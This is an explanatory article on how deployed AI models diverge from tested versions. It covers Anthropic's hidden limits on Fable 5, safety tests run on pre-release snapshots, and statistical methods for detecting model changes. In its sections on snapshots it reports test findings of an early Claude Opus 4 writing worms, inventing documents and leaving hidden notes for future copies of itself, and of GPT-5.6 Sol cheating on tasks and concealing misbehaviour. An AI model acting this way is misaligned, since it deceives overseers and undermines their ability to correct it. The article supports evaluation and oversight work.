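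Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on everyone else would be negligible, since a 20-point loss on 0.03% of questions would lower a general benchmark score by only 0.006 points. But if the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would apply to 30% or more of their requests. A benchmark of pretraining work could lose the full 20 points, and the tester would see only poor answers that otherwise looked ordinary.

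Anthropic justified having a restriction by arguing that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the company argued that a technical limit would stop it from helping those most willing to ignore the rule.

Researchers objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepts Anthropic openly filtering cyber and biology requests, but calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert asks why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier here too, and reports being unable to trust the model for model-building work.

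Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried about medical research that involves building AI.

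These critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself, but Anthropic gave way only on the secrecy. By June 10 it had announced that the limits would become visible and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely, whereas *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but the wish to restrict such use legitimate.

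In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic also explains why it had hidden the limits. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that making the limits visible might mean more harmless requests were flagged while it refined the classifiers.

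Results from tests of Fable 5 on AI development work in its first days are now hard to interpret. Anthropic promised to begin the change "this week" without giving a time, then suspended the model altogether on June 12. The current system card describes the visible fallback, and its changelog records that the company replaced an earlier safeguard, but the list of methods survives only in copies and quotations.

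### The return in July 2026

The suspension came after researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

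The announcement describes a new cyber classifier and mentions no change to the weights. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not give a rate. A coding benchmark run through the app on June 10 and again on July 2 could therefore include more answers from Opus 4.8 the second time, under the same name and with the same Fable 5 weights.

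Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic widens or narrows the margin as a normal part of running the service, so testers should expect the share of fallbacks to change each time.

### The case for hiding limits, and the case against

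Anthropic's argument about probing is sound, though limited. When blocks are visible, an attacker can see whether each attempt was blocked. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker has 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and each time the classifier blocks it, it rewinds the conversation and tries something else. If the service returned a poor answer instead, the attacker could not easily tell whether the limit had worked, the prompt was badly worded or the model had made a mistake.

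But honest users face the same uncertainty and have fewer ways to resolve it. A large rival laboratory can run the code it receives, compare it with other models' output and notice a pattern of failures. This takes time, which Anthropic would see as a benefit, but the laboratories that the limits target are also the best equipped to do this work. A student or small research group is more likely to accept the weak answer. After the system card disclosed that hidden limits existed, people working on AI also had reason to suspect every bad answer, including the great majority that the limits had not affected.

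Evaluators can count the questions affected by visible fallbacks and exclude them or score them separately, but they cannot tell which questions were affected by hidden limits, or whether any were. A low score on AI research tasks could therefore be due to a weak underlying model, limits imposed by the service, or both. This matters for safety as well as for fairness to competitors, because outsiders need such tests to judge how much AI can speed up its own development.

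The secrecy seems hard to justify for a service that people both measure and use for work. The case for secrecy is stronger where one successful probe could help someone build a weapon, yet Anthropic chose visible limits for cyber and biology from the start.

### Labelled responses and separate access for testers

Labelling each response with the model that produced it solves much of the problem for visible fallbacks. The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, used such records to split their results, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* recounts. On tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 the rate was 17.6%, and the combined figure was 22.0%. Comparing all the models on the same undiverted tasks was important, since the classifiers might have left Fable 5 with an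 easier or harder set than its rivals had. (The article also puts refusals at about 35% of tasks, which would make the combined figure 21.0%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently.)

The labels have to be easy to find. Claude Code recorded model switches as separate events in its logs, not in the answers, so evaluators had to search for them. A single label is not enough for a long task if one model did the first half and another finished it. Labels also work only if the provider attaches them honestly to every kind of intervention. A "Fable 5" label would have been accurate under the hidden limits, because the weights were Fable 5's, but the tester could not have learned from it about steering or an altered prompt.

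Providers can also give testers separate access to a version without the safeguards. Anthropic did this for some outside evaluators, and after the events of June it promised designated government partners early access to both new models and their safeguards. This avoids publishing details of the limits to everyone. But most independent benchmarkers had no access to Mythos 5. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests even on Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

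Testers with access to the unrestricted version still need to test the public one. By running the same questions through both in the same week, they can measure how much capability the limits remove, whether or not the provider has labelled them. To measure the loss from the hidden limits on AI development, an outsider would have needed to compare the public version with one known to be free of those limits.

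## Safety tests run on a version other than the one released

Outside safety testers usually receive a new model a few days or weeks before its release, often while the developer is still training it. They publish their findings under the model's public name, but the developer may never have released the snapshot they tested.

### Why testers receive an unfinished snapshot

Developers have a commercial reason to release a model soon after they finish it, but thorough testing takes weeks. If the weights are final ten days before the planned release and a test takes twenty days, either the tester starts on an earlier snapshot or the developer postpones the release.

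*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between giving testers enough time and testing the version that is released. With three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software an agent needs or repeat failed runs, so they find mostly obvious problems. With 20 working days, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, they can do all of this, but the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

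Most disclosed testing windows are short. The table takes its examples from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list based on system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list and a person spot-checked it, so it is only a guide. METR is a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio studies biological risks.

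| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | Earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint received four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before release | An early snapshot |
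| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not disclosed | Checkpoints received 12 and 10 days before release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

These cases may not be typical, because the list includes only tests whose length was disclosed. Testers may also have less working time than their access period suggests. A tester who receives a model seven days before release may have to report well before release for the developer to act on the findings.

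### What can change before release

Between a safety test and the model's release, the developer may continue post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, refuses and uses tools. It may also finish the filters, write the system prompt and choose the default reasoning effort. In the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) warned that performance in production could differ from the published numbers because of "system updates, final parameters, system prompt, and other factors".

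Some of these changes affect safety results without changing the weights. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. A tester who used the same weights through an API without that prompt would have measured worse handling of these requests than app users get.

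The comparison models change as well. OpenAI takes its comparison scores for live models from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it described at launch. The scores under "GPT-4o" in two system cards can therefore come from different snapshots.

### o1 and o3-mini

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 before its release on December 5, 2024, and published the results in a joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output.

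An agent that can't call its tools will fail tasks it might otherwise solve, so US AISI and UK AISI tried to work around the tool-calling faults. They ran preliminary tests on a few tasks, reviewed the results, adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. After the first full run they found more bugs, reduced them and ran all the tests again. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, this version of o1 solved 45% of the challenges in at least one of ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. The institutes thought a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests, but they made no claims about any other version.

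The joint report doesn't make clear which version of o1 the institutes tested. It gives a dated identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for each of the four comparison models, but none for o1. The institutes describe their version as an early one in one place and as a version released on December 5 in another.

OpenAI's own tests of o1 had a similar problem. In the system card, o1 often scored below o1-preview, the model it replaced, and the analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model or cut its thinking time. In a reply reproduced in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that the tests for dangerous capabilities had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

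This was meant to reassure customers, but it is a poor defence of a safety test, because the tests were supposed to establish whether o1 had dangerous capabilities and OpenAI had run them on a weaker model. The evidence that OpenAI tested a weaker model is a few social media posts by one employee. The critique's writer asked OpenAI which results came from the released o1, but the company gave no substantive answer in the two days before publication.

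Eight weeks after o1's release, OpenAI was much clearer about which version of o3-mini each test had used. People trying to provoke harmful answers and participants in two persuasion studies used a near-final checkpoint. All the other evaluations used the launched version. OpenAI argued that the launched version had the same base model as the near-final one, with only "small incremental post training improvements", so the risk recommendations based on the earlier tests "remain valid".

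The split probably exists because a company can rerun an automated test quickly but needs weeks to repeat a study with people. On January 4, 2025, 27 days before the launch, the near-final checkpoint entered an online arena run by the security company Gray Swan, where users tried to get past the model's safeguards. Their average success rate was 3.6%, compared with 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1.

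OpenAI carried over to the released model only its recommended risk ratings, such as Low or Medium, not its exact scores. That is reasonable if the final training was minor, because a small rise in the attack rate need not change a rating of Medium. But anyone who quotes 3.6% as a fact about the o3-mini that customers used is claiming more than OpenAI did.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week. OpenAI improved access for o3 and o4-mini by giving outside assessors the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, but METR's evaluation still covered earlier checkpoints. A separate group looked for weaknesses in how the two models handled images and received several checkpoints during its work. OpenAI grouped the results, so readers cannot attribute the scores to any one version.

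SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 also covered more than one snapshot. Testing two snapshots can be more informative than testing one, because a large difference between them would show that the model was still changing. But if the tester runs everything on both, eight days of testing leaves only about four for each.

In these cases the developer was testing for danger. With o1, the untested improvements meant that customers got a more capable model than the system card described. A similar mismatch can make a model look better on a public benchmark. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version whose weights it released ranked far lower when the site tested it.

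### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot. Apollo saw the snapshot try to write self-propagating worms, invent legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. But the snapshot deceived people so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

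Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed Apollo's findings largely to a fault in the early snapshot, which obeyed harmful instructions in system prompts far too readily. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. While investigating the fault, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause and made several changes to the training.

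Anthropic then released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It believed that the final Opus 4 behaved roughly like other deployed models in such situations, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit. That audit is evidence, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice not to deploy. But Apollo was there to reduce the blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment, and readers have only that assessment for the final model. The early snapshot's obvious fault may also have hidden subtler ones. If it deceived people mainly because it obeyed bad system prompts, Apollo had little chance to see what else might lead it to deceive them.

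Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports, citing the system card, that Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment. The UK institute had three working days with the same model.

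Declining to give an assessment is more useful than rushing out a "no problems found", because nobody can mistake it for a pass. Still, the public learned less from Apollo about Opus 4.6 than about the early version of Opus 4, even though Opus 4.6 was more capable.

### When results from an early snapshot carry over

Developers often defend early testing by arguing that the snapshot is close enough to set a bound on the final model. For capability, the argument can be written as a sum. Let *m* be the score a tester measured on the early snapshot, *g* the extra points that better prompts and tools would have drawn from the same weights, and *d* the change from later training. Then

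$$\text{best possible score of the released model} = m + g + d$$

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 60% or more, and the early snapshot scored 45%. The released model is below the threshold only if *g* and *d* total less than 15 points, and neither can be worked out from the 45% score. OpenAI acknowledged in the o1 system card, as it later did for o3-mini, that its results were only a lower bound on the potential risks. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* objects that anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound.

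The bound is more useful when an early snapshot scores high on a dangerous ability. If it already scores 70%, the developer can start preparing stronger safeguards at once. Later training could in principle make the model less able, but it more often teaches the model to refuse, which hides the ability without removing it. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini consistently refused to help with operational planning, while versions that OpenAI had trained not to refuse scored above 20% in every category.

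A low score carries over only if the unknown terms *d* and *g* are both small compared with the distance to the threshold. For o3-mini, *d* may be small enough, since OpenAI described the last changes as minor. The case for o1 is much weaker. In its own tests of o1, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. If a model solved 40 tasks out of 100 and 70% of its 60 failures were spurious, fixing the causes of those failures could raise its score to as much as 82. METR may have tested a different version of o1 from the one OpenAI tested, but its results show how large *g* can be when testers have little time with an unfamiliar model.

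This defence is even weaker for behaviour. A model usually needs a lot of training to gain a new ability, but a small amount can change what it tends to do. One missing dataset contributed to the early Opus 4 obeying harmful prompts, and OpenAI's April 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter users. The direction of such changes is hard to predict, so the released model may deceive more or less often than an early snapshot did in testing.

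Developers also train against the faults that testers report, so later improvements are hard to interpret. METR raises this problem in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour, and in one kind of incident it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, but would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

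The same doubt applies to any snapshot that passes a test its predecessor failed. Training may have removed the tendency or only its visible signs. Finding out requires repeating the test on the final version, but that may not be enough. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to settle the question.

### Access to the final and safeguards-removed versions

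OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with the safeguards removed. It also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness. This was much better access than for GPT-4.5, which METR tested for a week on an earlier checkpoint.

METR nevertheless could not reliably measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer.

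| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest of the three estimates for this model is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. METR relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

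When testers say "safeguards removed", they may mean that the developer switched off the filters around a model without changing its weights, or that it trained a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's pre-mitigation o3-mini was a helpful-only version, with different post-training from the launched model. Tests of a helpful-only version are good evidence of the released model's knowledge but poor evidence of its behavior, because the two versions were trained to behave differently.

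Recent system cards make it easier to tell which version produced a result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on a virology test, counting only the questions it did not refuse. The helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance on a task of reproducing biological AI models from papers. However, the label "pre-release" does not establish that the checkpoint was identical to the one OpenAI launched.

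Adjusting for refusals can change a score a great deal. On 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, Astra scored 48.4% overall and 63.5% after the adjustment. If OpenAI adjusted the score by dropping the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of them, and the higher score is a fair estimate for the whole test only if the refused questions were about as hard as the others.

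Anthropic has also become more specific about which version it tests. Abraham and Bucknall report that it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it used final snapshots unless otherwise specified. Outside testers may still get a version other than the released one, because Anthropic gives them various iterations of a model, with or without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

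METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 before its release. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic provided through an interview, a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic does not identify which snapshot METR evaluated. Its reprint of METR's findings has "Mythos 5.1" in square brackets throughout, presumably in place of a code name. A reporting standard such as STREAM could prevent this kind of omission.

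### The highest score over several snapshots

For some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reported the highest score among several internal snapshots of Opus 4.7, including versions with safeguards removed. This is a cautious way to check whether a model family has crossed a danger threshold, because if the highest score is below the threshold, all the other tested snapshots scored below it too.

Readers can't tell from the highest score what the released snapshot scored, and the highest score tends to overstate even the best snapshot's ability. Suppose that five snapshots are equally capable and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points above the snapshots' true level. If a developer compares that score with a single run of last year's model, the new model will seem better even if the two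 are equally capable.

The highest score can also come from a checkpoint that found a shortcut. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some interim checkpoints worked out that only one was correct because they could read a variable name containing "single_true". Astra itself scored zero, but the highest score across all checkpoints could have reflected the shortcut rather than skill in biology. OpenAI has since retired the test.

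The version without refusals may not always score highest. OpenAI ran three new biology tests on Astra and on a helpful-only version.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Provisional danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

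The helpful-only version did better on two tests and worse on one, and neither version reached a threshold. OpenAI gives both scores in the text, even where its summary table has only the better one. Giving both is more informative than giving only the better score, which is the cautious figure, because readers can also see how each version did.

The released model could still do better than the highest score across the tested snapshots if it was not among them, or if the tester used poor prompts for all of them. For behaviour, the maximum means little more than the worst result the tester saw. For deception in Opus 4, using the maximum would have meant reporting the early snapshot's results for a model that Anthropic had since retrained.

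### The US framework for access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Many models are still in training at that point, so the government could end up testing a version other than the one released. METR faced the same difficulty with GPT-5, receiving its first checkpoint 28 days before release.

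A right to early access does not determine which version the government will test. A developer could freeze the weights for the whole 30 days, which would make the results apply directly to the released model but delay the release by weeks. It could instead hand over an unfinished snapshot and keep training, in which case the government would test a different version from the one released, as the two institutes that tested o1 did. Because "up to" 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also provide access only three days before release, which would leave time for little more than a standard set of automated tests.

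It would be better for testers to start with an early snapshot and then do a short repeat on the final one. They could spend the first weeks building their tests and fixing problems with tools, then run the finished tests on the weights and safeguards that customers will get. OpenAI's offer of both early checkpoints and launch candidates for o3 was a step in this direction. The developer would have to name both versions and leave several days between the end of training and the release. For capability tests, repeating a sample of the original tasks might be enough to show that little had changed. For tests of deception like Apollo's, testers should repeat the whole set, because the developer may have since trained the model on the faults they reported.

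## Statistical tests that detect a change from outside

Several research groups have developed tests that detect a change in a hosted model by comparing its answers at different times. For a given prompt and fixed settings, the endpoint's output distribution is the probability of each possible answer. The tester uses a sample of answers from yesterday's distribution, *P*, and another from today's, *Q*, to decide whether *P* = *Q*. The same test can compare two companies that host the same weights, or a host with a copy of the model that the tester runs.

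A test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or it can miss a real change. Testers usually fix the acceptable rate of false alarms in advance, often at 5%. The test's power is the share of real changes it then catches. Collecting more answers increases the power but costs more.

### The trouble with single answers and benchmark scores

The simplest test is whether a service's answers exactly match those from a local copy of the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two small models with published weights on their own machines and sent the same 100 prompts to API services at temperature zero. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. Batching and rounding can cause such differences even when the model is the same, so an honest host would also fail this test.

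Benchmark scores can stay nearly the same when the model changes. Hosts often save memory by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for Llama-3-70B and 77.8% for a version quantised to 8 bits. On GPQA Diamond, the quantised version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. Asking a model about itself doesn't help either, since models answered questions about their own size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time.

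Running a benchmark often enough to tell when a model changed is also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues report that one project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers. Their test needs a measure of similarity between two answers, called a kernel. They use one based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ. Their kernel *k* counts the positions where the texts agree. From it they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

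$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Each of the first two terms is the average similarity of two answers from the same source, and the last is twice the average similarity of answers from different sources. If the two sources have the same distribution of answers, the terms cancel. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, and an update lowers the "yes" rate to 50%. Two old answers agree with probability 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.5, and an old and a new one with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

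Even when the model hasn't changed, chance makes the measured MMD differ from zero. A permutation test shows how large the MMD tends to get by chance. The tester pools all the answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

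The kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss some differences entirely. If one model answers "A B" or "B A" equally often and another answers "A A" or "B B" equally often, both letters are equally common at each position and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can detect every difference need far more answers. An exact-match kernel, for example, can't distinguish models by their long answers if no two answers are identical.

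They tested the method on five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters by asking each to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking (hiding a statistical pattern in the text to identify its origin later). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected every swap of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where it detected some swaps only about three quarters of the time.

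Cai and colleagues got worse results from the same test. Its power against quantised versions of three small models stayed below 20%. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, it flagged a change about as often as it would have if nothing had changed. The median of 77.4% is therefore a poor guide to how well the test will work on a particular model, and the test could easily miss a fault that affects a minority of requests, such as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025.

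### Hosts that serve the same weights differently

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 met that criterion.

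| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| DeepInfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's outputs varied less than they should have. In three sample continuations of one text about a book of interviews, its endpoint named the same publisher and year each time, while Meta's weights produced varied details. A host could cause this by running the right weights with a different sampling setting, so the difference doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model.

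A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. All of Together's endpoints passed even though it had disclosed that it used quantisation, so the test may have missed real differences. (Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together and state that they didn't share the results with any host before publication.) On the most expensive endpoint, the three sets of prompts cost $0.14, $0.83 and $0.93 to run, which is cheap for a single audit but not for hourly checks.

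In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) later found that hosts also differ in how much they change over time. They send 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compare the answers with an earlier set. In November 2025 they monitored several hosts of Kimi K2, a model with published weights. The endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, showed no change, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected one. DeepInfra's Llama endpoints had all passed the 2024 audit, so a host's good result for one model in one year is weak evidence about how it will serve another model later.

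### Logprob tracking

Text output discards useful evidence because it shows only which token the model produced, not how close the alternatives were. Where an API returns logprobs, a single request gives the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. Chauvin and colleagues use these probabilities in a test called logprob tracking, which sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token.

The logprobs vary between identical requests for the same reasons that answers do at temperature zero, so the test compares averages:

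1. Send the prompt *N* times in each of the two periods and record the logprobs.
2. List every token that appeared in any reply. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average the logprobs for each token within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. With *n* tokens and averages *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>*, this gives the statistic

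$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i-b_i\right|$$

5. Use a permutation test, as before, to find how often chance would produce so large an *S*.

Suppose the replies contain only three tokens, and the tester sends ten requests on Monday and ten on Tuesday.

| Token | Monday's average | Tuesday's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| "The" | −1.80 | −1.70 | 0.10 |
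| "Hello" | −2.60 | −2.75 | 0.15 |

Here *S* is 0.28 ÷ 3, or about 0.093. If single logprobs typically differ from their average by 0.05, an average of ten typically differs by only about 0.016, and *S* would usually be near 0.02 if nothing had changed. A value of 0.093 would therefore be strong evidence of a change, although the most probable token is still "It" and a user would not notice the change.

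Even a one-letter prompt can reveal an update that concerns, say, medical advice, because training usually alters all the weights at once, which slightly shifts the model's answers to unrelated prompts too. Gao and colleagues also trained a model on computer code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia text. Longer prompts improved logprob tracking by only about one percentage point.

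### The TinyChange comparison

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange and applied it to five models of up to 8 billion parameters. It produces 58 altered versions of each model by training it further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest alterations include a single training step on one conversation.

Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair of different models than to a randomly chosen pair of identical ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The benchmark method in the table uses 100 algebra questions from MMLU. Costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

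| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Repeated benchmark | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the benchmark overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate overall. The benchmark did well partly because it compared accuracy on each question separately. A total score would have hidden gains on some questions that offset losses on others. But logprob tracking cost less than 1/2,000 as much as the benchmark and was better at finding very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the benchmark needed one in 16 to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half.

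The yearly costs cover one answer to each prompt every hour. Each test used ten answers per prompt from each period, so a tester would need ten hours to collect a new sample at that rate.

All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, which adjusts a model by training a small set of additional weights. One step of LoRA moved the weights of a small model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. Developers use LoRA widely because it is cheap, so this weakness matters in practice. The benchmark also leaves out changes to the system prompt and serving software, and it hasn't been tried on models close in size to the leading ones.

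### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the output text and so works with the majority of APIs, which don't return logprobs. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two candidate first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt nearly always gets the same first token before and after a small change to the model. A border input sometimes gets one token and sometimes the other, and a small change can break the tie.

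The mathematics explains why a low temperature helps. With only two candidate tokens, how easily a test can detect a change depends on

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, *p* is the probability of the first token, *T* is the temperature and *δ* is how far the change in the weights moves the gap between the two scores. If the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) is ¼ at any temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. If they are not tied, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks even faster than *T*<sup>2</sup>, and the ratio falls to zero.

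For example, suppose *δ* is 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the change raises a tied token's probability from 50% to 50.5%, which would take many thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises from 50% to 88%, which a few dozen requests would reveal. A token that started a full point ahead would have a probability of almost exactly 100% at the lower temperature, both before and after the change.

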